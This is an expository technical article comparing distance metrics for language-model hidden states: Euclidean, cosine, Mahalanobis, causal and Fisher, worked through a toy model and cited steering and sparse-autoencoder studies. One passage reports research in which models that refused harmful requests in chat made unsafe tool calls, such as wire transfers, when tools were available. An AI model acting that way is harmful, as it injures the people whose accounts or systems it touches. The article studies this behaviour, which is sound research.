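# Distance between hidden states in neural networks: which metric tracks behaviour

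## Hidden states, outputs and what a distance between them is for

A large language model turns text into vectors and transforms them, layer by layer, into a prediction of what comes next. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector the network computes at one layer and one position in the text; activation space is the set of possible hidden states. Researchers who alter a model from the inside, compare two models or look for abnormal inputs need to measure how far apart two hidden states are. They usually use straight-line (Euclidean) distance or the angle between the vectors. For most purposes, these measures are useful only if larger values go with larger changes in what the model does, which is often not true of straight-line distance.

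Activation steering changes a hidden state h during a forward pass (one run of the network over its input) to change the output. It usually adds a fixed vector v at some strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) uses a common method to compute v, averaging the difference between hidden states on examples that show a behaviour and matched examples that show its opposite.

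Anomaly detection compares a new hidden state with the states the model produced on a reference set of inputs, and flags it as out-of-distribution if it lies too far from them. The choice of distance determines which states are flagged.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose parts Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Each token picks out one row of an embedding matrix, and this row is the starting vector for its position. A stack of layers then updates the vector. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the vectors at the same and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at its own position.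 Both blocks add their result to the vector that was already there:

h(new) = h(old) + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

Each token therefore has one running vector, called the residual stream, that persists from the bottom of the network to the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt yields 3,200 hidden states, counting one after each layer.

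The final hidden state at the last position determines the next token. The network first normalises it, which brings it to a standard scale, and then multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token a, its logit, is the inner product of its row with the normalised state: z(a) = w(a) · h. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

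p(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b), where the sum runs over all tokens b

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole output step as softmax(W_U LN(h)), where W_U is the unembedding and LN is the normalisation. To write an answer, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a step in activation space that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the output, however long the step is. The effect of a step at an earlier layer is harder to predict, because later layers can amplify or cancel the change before it reaches the logits.

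### How much two outputs differ

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that two hidden states should count as close when the probability distributions they produce are close. The behavioural difference between two states is then the difference between their output distributions. Statistics has standard measures of this difference, and two are in common use.

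The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average, over tokens drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and after an intervention gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL from the first distribution to the second is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37 nats, so KL is not symmetric and is not a distance in the strict sense. It also has no upper limit, and it grows very large when q gives almost no probability to a token that p makes likely.

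The Hellinger distance avoids both features. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, use it in the form

d(p, q) = (1/√2) √ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))²

which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, up to a constant. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. For the yes/no case it is about 0.32 in either direction.

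When p and q are nearly equal, KL is about four times the square of the Hellinger distance, so the two measures carry the same information. KL behaves like a squared length, so doubling a small step roughly quadruples KL.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, whose unembedding rows are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 0.3). The state is the final one, after normalisation, so each token's logit is the dot product of the state and that token's row. At the state (0, 0), all three logits are zero and every token has probability 1/3. We can then compare two moves of 0.1 from this state, one along each axis.

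| State | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | KL from the start (nats) | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.402 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.0133 | 0.058 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The two steps have the same Euclidean length, but in KL the step along the first axis has 132.5 times the effect of the step along the second. This ratio approaches 133.3 as the steps shrink. In Hellinger distance the ratio is about 11.5, roughly the square root of the KL ratio.

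The unembedding rows explain the gap. A and B have entries of opposite sign on the first axis, so a step along it raises one logit and lowers the other. Only C has a non-zero entry on the second axis, and that entry is small, so a step along it changes only C's logit, and only slightly. The Fisher metric, which measures a small step by the KL divergence it causes in the output, generalises this calculation to every direction.

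### Four questions about distance

People use "the distance between hidden states" to answer quite different questions. The table shows sensitivity, which is how strongly the output reacts to a small step from a given state. Sensitivity depends on the direction of the step and on the starting state, and we can infer little from it about states that are far away.

Measuring the distance between two given states of one model is a separate problem. In the toy model, (0, 0) and (3, 0) are three units apart, and KL from the first to the second is 4.9 nats. The states (3, 0) and (6, 0) are also three units apart on the same axis, but KL is only 0.012 nats. Token A already has 99.75% of the probability at (3, 0), so moving further along the axis barely changes the output. Over such distances, one must also choose which path to measure along. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the hidden states for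 the days of the week lie around a loop. A path from Monday to Thursday can go through Tuesday and Wednesday or straight across the middle, where ordinary prompts produce no states.

Hidden states from different models cannot be compared by subtracting one from the other. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per state and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584, and even when two models have the same width, the tenth number in one does not correspond to the tenth number in the other. Comparisons therefore use relations between states within each model. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checks whether two models rank the same pairs of texts in the same order, from nearest to farthest. A similarity index can also compare two models, by reducing two whole sets of hidden states to one number, but it does not give a distance between any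 two individual states.

How typical a state is can be measured without looking at the output. Suppose that on ordinary inputs the second coordinate of the toy model never exceeds 0.05, while the first varies freely between −1 and 1. The state (0, 0.1) is then very unusual, though it changes the output by only 0.0001 nats. The state (0.1, 0) is ordinary but changes the output 133 times as much. A detector based on sensitivity would miss the unusual state, and a steering method that measured its steps only by typicality could count a step as small even if it changed the output a lot. Wurgaft and colleagues define one metric that assigns greater length to movement where hidden states rarely occur and another that measures movement by the change in the output. They then test whether the two metrics lead to similar paths, which the definitions do not guarantee.

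### Next token, whole answer, action

So far, "what the model does" has meant its distribution over the next token, but users care about its answers and, increasingly, about what it does with tools.

KL for whole answers is defined the same way, but the sum is over all possible strings instead of all tokens. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because there are infinitely many strings. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, estimate it by sampling answers from the first model, computing the exact next-token KL at each position, and adding up the results. This works because the KL between two distributions over texts equals the expected sum of the next-token KLs, an identity that *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives for texts of fixed length. Small effects therefore accumulate, so an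 intervention that produces a KL of 0.0133 nats at every token produces about 2.7 nats over a 200-token answer.

The sum still takes no account of meaning. Shifting a tenth of the probability from "large" to "big" yields the same next-token KL as shifting it from "safe" to "unsafe", if the starting probabilities are the same. Yet a single token can decide an answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled the continuations of answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, from each token in turn. In one factual question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where nearly all the probability moved to a wrong name. They found such forks even at punctuation marks. A metric based on the next token cannot distinguish a fork from a harmless choice of words.

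Steering experiments show the same gap. Raj chose steering strengths by their effect on two-option questions, then had a language model grade free-form answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the effect carried over to free-form answers. The average score was 1.35 with steering against the behaviour, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. A distance that perfectly predicted the two-option results would therefore have wrongly predicted that steering against hallucination lowers the free-form score.

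Steering can also change outputs in ways that the usual summary scores don't capture. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models on 11 datasets and had a language model rate the answers on 15 traits, such as formality, ambiguity and depth of reasoning. The shift was statistically significant in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, dataset and trait. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, is commonly used to check for damage from steering, but its correlation with the trait scores was at most 0.38.

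How closely hidden states match behaviour can depend on how the behaviour is measured, even for the same words. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared eight models' hidden states for 5,000 nouns with the models' answers in two psychological tasks. Similarities inferred from forced choices between words matched the hidden states substantially better than those inferred from free association.

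A model's words and actions can differ even more. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools such as a wire-transfer function available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. They also found a direction in the residual stream associated with refusal. A low value along this direction predicted unsafe calls fairly well, but resetting the value to its level in chat prevented only some of them, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

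Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a looser connection between hidden states and behaviour in a simpler setting, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key and pass a locked door on a small grid. Before the model began to reason, a probe (a small classifier that takes hidden states as input) classified whether the model held the key with 100% accuracy on unseen states, but the model's moves at that point often did not fit the situation the probes recovered. After reasoning, its moves fitted better, although the probes were less accurate. Editing the hidden states along the directions the probes relied on gave only limited control over the next move. A distance that tracks what a probe can recover from a hidden state may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do.

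## Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and covariance-scaled distances

The Euclidean distance between two hidden states h and h′ is the length of the straight line that joins them:

‖h − h′‖ = √ Σ (hᵢ − h′ᵢ)², where the sum runs over the coordinates

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, seen from the origin:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Neither Euclidean nor cosine distance takes into account the layers that turn the hidden state into an output, so they can track behaviour only if training happens to place states that produce similar outputs close together.

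*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) explains that using Euclidean distance means assuming that every axis matters equally and that length carries meaning, while using cosine similarity means assuming that only direction matters. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both metrics rank a state's neighbours in the same order.

Park and colleagues point out that much interpretability work assumes a flat, often Euclidean, geometry. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) criticises Euclidean distance for weighting all 4,096 directions of a residual stream equally when, according to the paper, most of them barely affect the output.

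Both sets of assumptions fail in the toy model. Two steps of length 0.1 from (0, 0) differ 133-fold in KL, so the axes do not matter equally. The states (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, yet token A has 87% of the probability at the first and 99.75% at the second, and the KL between them is 0.46 nats. In a real transformer, cosine's assumption that length does not matter is close to true for the last hidden state before the final normalisation, because that step brings every vector to a standard length. The assumption is less safe at earlier layers, because later blocks add to the vector, and the same addition turns a short vector further than a long one.

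### The reparameterisation argument

There is also a general argument that Euclidean distance cannot be relied on to track behaviour, whatever the model. It has four steps.

1. The next step of the network reads the hidden state through a matrix. At the output, the logits are Wh, where W is the unembedding and h is the normalised final state.
2. Take any invertible matrix M. If we replace every state h with Mh and the matrix W with WM⁻¹, the logits become WM⁻¹Mh = Wh. The two networks therefore produce the same output on every input.
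3. A behavioural difference depends only on outputs, so it is the same in both networks for every pair of inputs.
4. The Euclidean distance between two states changes from ‖h − h′‖ to ‖M(h − h′)‖. These are equal for all pairs only if M is a rotation or a reflection.

A rule for converting Euclidean distance into behavioural difference that is right for one of these networks is therefore wrong for the other.

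In the toy model, suppose M multiplies the second coordinate of every state by 100. To compensate, we divide the second column of the unembedding by 100, so the row for token C becomes (0, 0.003). The step from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1) becomes a step from (0, 0) to (0, 10). C's logit after the step is still 0.003 × 10 = 0.03, and all the probabilities are the same as before the rescaling. But the step along the second axis is now 100 times as long as the step along the first, even though the step along the first still has a much larger effect.

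Cosine similarity is no more stable. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. After the change they are (1, 100) and (1, −100), with a cosine of −0.9998. Dividing the second coordinate by 100 instead gives a cosine of 0.9998. In all three versions the model gives token A a probability of 83% at one state and 89% at the other.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same freedom to rescale coordinates in recommender systems, which score an item for a user by the inner product of two learned vectors. If the training penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices of vectors, stretching a coordinate of the item vectors and shrinking the matching coordinate of the user vectors by the same factor changes neither the predictions nor the training loss. They showed that when the vectors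 have as many coordinates as there are items, one such rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items 0.

Picozzi applied random, uneven changes of coordinates to language models without changing their outputs. Agreement between the models' output distributions therefore stayed constant to machine precision, but agreement measured from their hidden states degraded steadily.

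### Which coordinates a trained network can have

Standard transformers allow only some of these changes of coordinates. Each block first normalises the residual stream, which involves dividing by the vector's length. Stretching one axis changes that length by different factors for different states, and no later matrix can undo this. Rotations remain possible because they preserve length, though the type of normalisation restricts which ones. They also leave Euclidean distances and cosines unchanged.

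Training narrows the choice further. Steck and colleagues showed that applying the penalty to each matrix separately, much as weight decay does in deep learning, removes the freedom to rescale and makes the solution unique up to rotation. Even these rotations are not equivalent in practice. Guda's post about residual streams describes a 2023 finding by Elhage and colleagues, who saw a few fixed coordinates develop unusual statistics during training and traced most of the effect to Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

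Part of the argument still holds exactly, because a normalisation layer usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain after dividing by the length. Multiplying one gain by 100 and dividing the matching column of the next matrix by 100 leaves every output unchanged. This is the same change as in the toy model, whose state is a normalised one. Two analysts can therefore get different distances for the same model if only one of them merges the gains into the next matrix before measuring. Inside an attention head, the vectors that carry information between positions pass through two matrices with only a weighted average in between, so the second matrix can be adjusted to compensate for any invertible change of coordinates made by the first.

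The argument still applies in other cases, but less strongly. Training selects particular coordinates, but penalties on large weights and the details of the optimiser determine which ones, and these have no evident connection with how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction. Steck and colleagues leave open whether even the unique solution gives the best similarities.

Bouhsine replies that training causes the problem, not cosine similarity. Keeping the vectors at length 1 throughout training prevents arbitrary rescaling. Normalising them only afterwards does not help, because the scaling has already distorted the angles. This defence applies to models trained to produce comparable embeddings, such as sentence encoders. Bouhsine concedes that the problem remains in the inner layers of deep networks, because several training techniques each impose their own scaling at each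 layer.

A similar ambiguity affects the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Euclidean distance can be used consistently if only rotated copies of a network count as the same, but not if copies related by any invertible change do. In either case, only experiments can show whether Euclidean distance tracks behaviour in the coordinates that training produces.

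### Changes of equal length with unequal effects

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens in four early transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet), each with 768 coordinates per state. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for about 99% or more of the average similarity. In the final layer, the coordinate that contributed most had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

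A coordinate with a large constant value would only push all similarities towards 1. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these coordinates also determined which pairs looked similar by removing them and recomputing the similarities. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, the similarities without the top coordinate explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, they explained 99.8%. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

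They then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the resulting change in the model's predictions with KL divergence. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's output, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. This does not show that standardised cosine similarity tracks the model's behaviour, because the comparison was with human judgements and not the model's output.

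A more recent experiment compared two types of change with the same Euclidean length. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, either rotated hidden states in random directions without changing their length or rescaled them without changing their direction. They did this at every position in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model whose states in those layers typically have lengths of 15 to 25. A rotation that moved each state by a distance of 1 raised the loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) by 0.368. Rescaling by the same distance raised it by 0.009, a 42.9-fold difference when calculated from the unrounded values. At a distance of 20 the ratio was only 1.4, because both changes severely damaged the predictions.

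Rescaling did more damage than rotation on a test of subject-verb agreement, the reverse of their order on loss. At a distance of 5, rescaling cut accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation by 1.6. Rescaling leaves the cosine similarity with the original state at exactly 1, so that measure does not detect the change. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses a different type of normalisation, rescaling did more damage to loss as well, with small rescalings about five times as harmful as rotations. The experiment used five random seeds and a single grammatical phenomenon, so the results are weak evidence about grammar in general. They do show that neither length nor angle ranks changes correctly across tasks and models.

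### Plateaus

Equal steps along a single straight line can also have unequal effects. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer and replaced one of them with each of 50 evenly spaced points on the line between the two. At each point they measured how far the final hidden state had moved.

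One pair of prompts described a house at the end of the street and differed only in the last word, "very" or "in", for which the most likely next tokens were "quiet" and "a". The output hardly changed near either end of the line between the two prompts' activations, and almost all of the change occurred in a sharp jump in between. For another pair, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions, or plateaus, which roughly correspond to differences in meaning.

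They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. They saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma. They mainly measured output change by Euclidean distance at the last layer, which is open to the objections above, but the difference in logits between the top two predictions followed much the same curve in the examples they plotted.

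A linear change of coordinates cannot fix this failure, because equal steps along a straight line stay equal after any such change. A distance can distinguish the middle of a plateau from its edge only if it depends on where the step is taken.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated a hidden state towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer crossed a threshold. Rotating the same state by the same angle always gives the same Euclidean distance and cosine similarity to the original, but sensitivity measured by KL divergence differed up to about 70-fold between directions.

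They also compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. If the response depends on a weighted sum of the squared components along the two directions, the threshold traces an ellipse. They replaced the exponent 2 in this sum with a fitted value, p. For random directions and for the main axes of variation in the data, p was close to 2. For directions that separate matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the median p was about 2.3, which means the model is less sensitive to mixtures than an ellipse would predict from its sensitivity to each direction alone.

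This matters for any metric that measures steps by a weighted sum of squares, as every metric in the rest of this section does. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to go only about 5% further than the ellipse predicts. If the same formula held for a mixture of 100 directions, the excess would be about 35%.

### Reconstruction error and output error

Sparse autoencoders provide a practical test of Euclidean distance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat these directions, called latents, as candidates for the concepts a model represents. Training minimises the squared Euclidean distance between the state and its reconstruction, along with a penalty or limit on the number of active latents. If Euclidean distance tracks behaviour, then when a reconstruction is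 close to the original state, substituting it for the original should leave the model's output nearly unchanged.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee called the errors in sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions pathological. He had put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and compared them with random points at the same Euclidean distance from the original hidden states. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), the reconstructions changed the next-token distribution more than the random points did, as measured by KL divergence.

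Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the gap to how the random errors were chosen. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim drew random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real states and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. In layer 6, these errors had nearly the same effect as the autoencoder's, but in other layers the match varied considerably.

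The autoencoder's errors therefore look much less abnormal than they first did. But the correction does not show that Euclidean distance tracks behaviour any better, because random errors of the same length have different effects depending on whether their directions follow the covariance of the data.

The autoencoder's errors are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original state predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. An error that recurs in the same contexts can distort the same behaviour each time, and an average squared distance does not show this pattern.

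*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and number of active latents while each preserves some linear read-out of the state better than the other. The toy model's two steps of 0.1 are a simple case, because as reconstruction errors they have the same size but very different effects on the output.

Even steps in exactly opposite directions can affect the model differently. Removing an active latent subtracts a vector from the hidden state, and doubling the latent adds the same vector, so the two changes have the same Euclidean length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* also reports Jack Lindsey's 2024 finding that removal affected the model's performance significantly more. Changing the weights in a weighted sum of squares would not capture this difference, because any such sum gives a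 step and its opposite the same length.

It is less clear how far reconstruction scores mislead researchers in practice. In the research log *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?*, mongoobi (2026) compared autoencoders for Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. After training on 10 million tokens, the larger model's autoencoder scored better on the share of variance explained, but the smaller model's scored better on a measure based on the model's loss. This disagreement had vanished by 50 million tokens, so the early reversal was an effect of too little training. At 100 million, the larger model's advantage was 0.096 in variance explained and 0.009 in the loss-based score. Because these scores measure different things, the tenfold gap is only weak evidence of a distortion, and the comparison rests on three or four training runs.

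### Where Euclidean distance is adequate

Euclidean distance is still adequate for measuring the strength of a single steering vector. Along a fixed direction from a fixed state, every metric considered here ranks small steps in the same order, and changing the metric only changes the unit. Euclidean distance becomes unreliable for comparisons between directions, layers or models, or when the path leaves a plateau.

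Euclidean distance also does well where the output is about equally sensitive in all the relevant directions. This seems closer to true in the later layers of some networks. *FishBack* (2026) found that Euclidean steering was no longer significantly worse than steering based on the Fisher metric at about three quarters of the depth of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Janiak and colleagues' results suggest that Euclidean distance also works well between similar prompts, where the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Bouhsine's argument supports both Euclidean and cosine distance for embeddings trained with their length fixed at 1, although they measure whatever similarity the training objective rewarded.

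### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

A common remedy for uneven coordinates is to measure each direction in units of the data's own spread. Let μ be the mean of the hidden states on a reference set of inputs, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, whose entries give the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Whitening replaces h with

h̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

so that the new states have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean is the length of the whitened vector:

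d_M(h, μ) = √ [ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

Replacing μ with another state h′ gives the Mahalanobis distance between two states. Standardising, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, is a simpler version that rescales each coordinate separately without removing the correlations between coordinates.

Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If every state h becomes Mh, then a difference δ = h − h′ becomes Mδ and the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ. The squared distance is then

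(Mδ)ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ (Mδ) = δᵀ Mᵀ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ M⁻¹ M δ = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

which is the original value. In practice the result is only approximate. A state with 4,096 coordinates has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and analysts often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make its inverse stable. The identity matrix is tied to particular coordinates, so this brings back some of the dependence on them.

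If the toy model's coordinates are independent and uniform over their ordinary ranges (−1 to 1 and −0.05 to 0.05), their standard deviations are 0.577 and 0.029. The step from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) then has a Mahalanobis length of 0.17, and the step from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1) has a length of 3.46. The second step is 20 times as long as the first, although it has far less effect on the output. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 doesn't change the second step's Mahalanobis length, because the step and the standard deviation both grow by a factor of 100.

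The formula for Mahalanobis distance doesn't include the unembedding, so changing the unembedding can't change the distance. If we change C's unembedding row from (0, 0.3) to (0, 30) without changing the states, every Mahalanobis distance stays the same, but the KL for the step to (0, 0.1) rises from 0.0001 to 1.0 nats. A distance can therefore be independent of coordinates and still fail to track behaviour. Mahalanobis distance measures how typical a state is, which is why anomaly detectors use it.

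In real models, how much hidden states vary along a direction is related to how strongly that direction affects the output, but the relationship does not support Mahalanobis distance as a measure of behaviour. Lee and Heimersheim found that random steps following the data's covariance changed GPT-2's output more than steps of the same Euclidean length in uniformly random directions. Mahalanobis distance counts steps along high-variance directions as shorter, so on average it corrects in the wrong direction here. Timkey and van Schijndel's dominant coordinates are the opposite case, with high variance and little influence on the output.

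Guda's measurements are mixed too. The unembedding row of the predicted token lay at 84° to 87° from the main axes of variance, on average over layers. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so these angles show only a lack of close alignment. Yet scrambling the states within the highest-variance directions, excluding the predicted token's own direction, changed the generated text after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 tokens for a random set of directions. Some of that gap may arise because states tend to have larger components in high-variance directions, so scrambling those components moves the states further.

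### The causal inner product

Covariance can also describe the unembedding instead of the hidden states. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed this in 2024 for concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to. They wanted the directions for such concepts to be perpendicular, and called an inner product with this property causal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation (2025)* restates their concrete example, which uses the covariance Σ_W of the unembedding row of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For two directions u and v in the space of unembedding rows,

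⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ v

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses an equivalent method, multiplying the unembedding rows by Σ_W^(−1/2) and taking ordinary inner products. It treats inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

Hidden states need the opposite transformation, so that their inner products with the unembedding rows, and thus the logits, stay the same up to a constant shift. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the pair of maps as A(w − w₀) for an unembedding row w, with w₀ a constant vector, and (Aᵀ)⁻¹h for a hidden state. With A = Σ_W^(−1/2), the hidden state becomes Σ_W^(1/2) h, and the squared distance between two states is

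d_C(h, h′)² = (h − h′)ᵀ Σ_W (h − h′)

Here the covariance appears without an inverse. The right-hand side is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary. A step that raises every logit equally has length zero, as it should. If we change the coordinates of the hidden states and compensate in the unembedding, the distance stays the same.

In the toy model, Σ_W is diagonal, with entries 2.667 and 0.02. The lengths of the two steps from (0, 0) are as follows.

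| Distance | Step to (0.1, 0) | Step to (0, 0.1) | After multiplying the second coordinate by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 10 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.17 | 3.46 | unchanged |
| Causal | 0.163 | 0.014 | unchanged |
| Hellinger, between the outputs | 0.058 | 0.005 | unchanged |

The causal distance puts the two steps in the right order, and the ratio between its values is about 11.5, almost the same as for the Hellinger distance. Half the squared causal distance is 0.0133 for one step and 0.0001 for the other, which matches the KL values.

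The match is this close only because all three tokens are equally likely at (0, 0). Σ_W gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, whatever the current prediction. The moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and from (3, 0) to (6, 0) therefore have the same causal length, though the first changes the output far more. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, nearly all tokens are very improbable at any given position, yet their logits count as much as those of the likely ones. The distance also applies only to the final hidden state, because Σ_W doesn't account for the layers between an earlier state and the output. The Fisher metric weights tokens by the model's current probabilities instead, and it also applies to earlier layers.

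## The Fisher metric: distance by change in the model's prediction

The Fisher metric weights each token by its current probability, so the length of a step depends on the state it starts from. For a small step, half the squared Fisher length approximates the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the step.

### Deriving the metric at the final layer

Let h be the normalised final state, so that token a has the logit w(a) · h. The logarithm of its probability is this logit minus a term that is the same for every token:

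log p(a) = w(a) · h − Z(h), where Z(h) = log Σ exp(w(b) · h)

A step δ changes the logit of token a by w(a) · δ and the common term from Z(h) to Z(h + δ). Putting both changes into the definition of KL gives

KL = Z(h + δ) − Z(h) − w̄ · δ

where w̄ = Σ p(a) w(a) is the average unembedding row under the current prediction. This formula is exact for steps of any size.

For small steps, we can expand Z(h + δ) in powers of δ. The gradient of Z at h is w̄, so the first-order term cancels against −w̄ · δ, and KL grows with the square of the step. The second-order term contains the matrix of second derivatives of Z:

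H = Σ p(a) (w(a) − w̄)(w(a) − w̄)ᵀ

This is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current prediction. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Fisher metric at the final layer, and √(δᵀHδ) is the Fisher length of the step δ. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that δᵀHδ is the variance of the logit changes w(a) · δ over tokens drawn from the current prediction. A step is therefore long if it raises the logits of some likely tokens relative to others, and has zero length if it raises every logit equally.

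In the toy model at (0, 0), each token has probability 1/3. The first entries of the unembedding rows are 2, −2 and 0, with mean 0 and variance (4 + 4 + 0)/3 = 8/3. The second entries are 0, 0 and 0.3, with mean 0.1 and variance (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.02. The covariance between the two is zero, so H = diag(8/3, 0.02). The formula gives ½ × 8/3 × 0.1² = 0.0133 nats for the step to (0.1, 0) and ½ × 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0001 nats for the step to (0, 0.1). Both match the KL values calculated from the probabilities.

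### Small steps and large ones

When all tokens are equally likely, H equals Σ_W, the unweighted covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary, which the causal distance uses. The causal distance is therefore the Fisher length at a uniform prediction, applied at every state. It doesn't depend on the prompt, but it is wrong wherever the model is confident. At (3, 0), where token A is nearly certain, the first entry of H is about 0.01, while the same entry of Σ_W is 2.67.

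| Move | Fisher estimate ½ δᵀHδ, with H from the starting state | KL (nats) | Half the squared causal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 |
| (0, 0) to (3, 0) | 12 | 4.9 | 12 |
| (3, 0) to (6, 0) | 0.045 | 0.012 | 12 |
| (3, 0) to (0, 0) | 0.045 | 1.08 | 12 |

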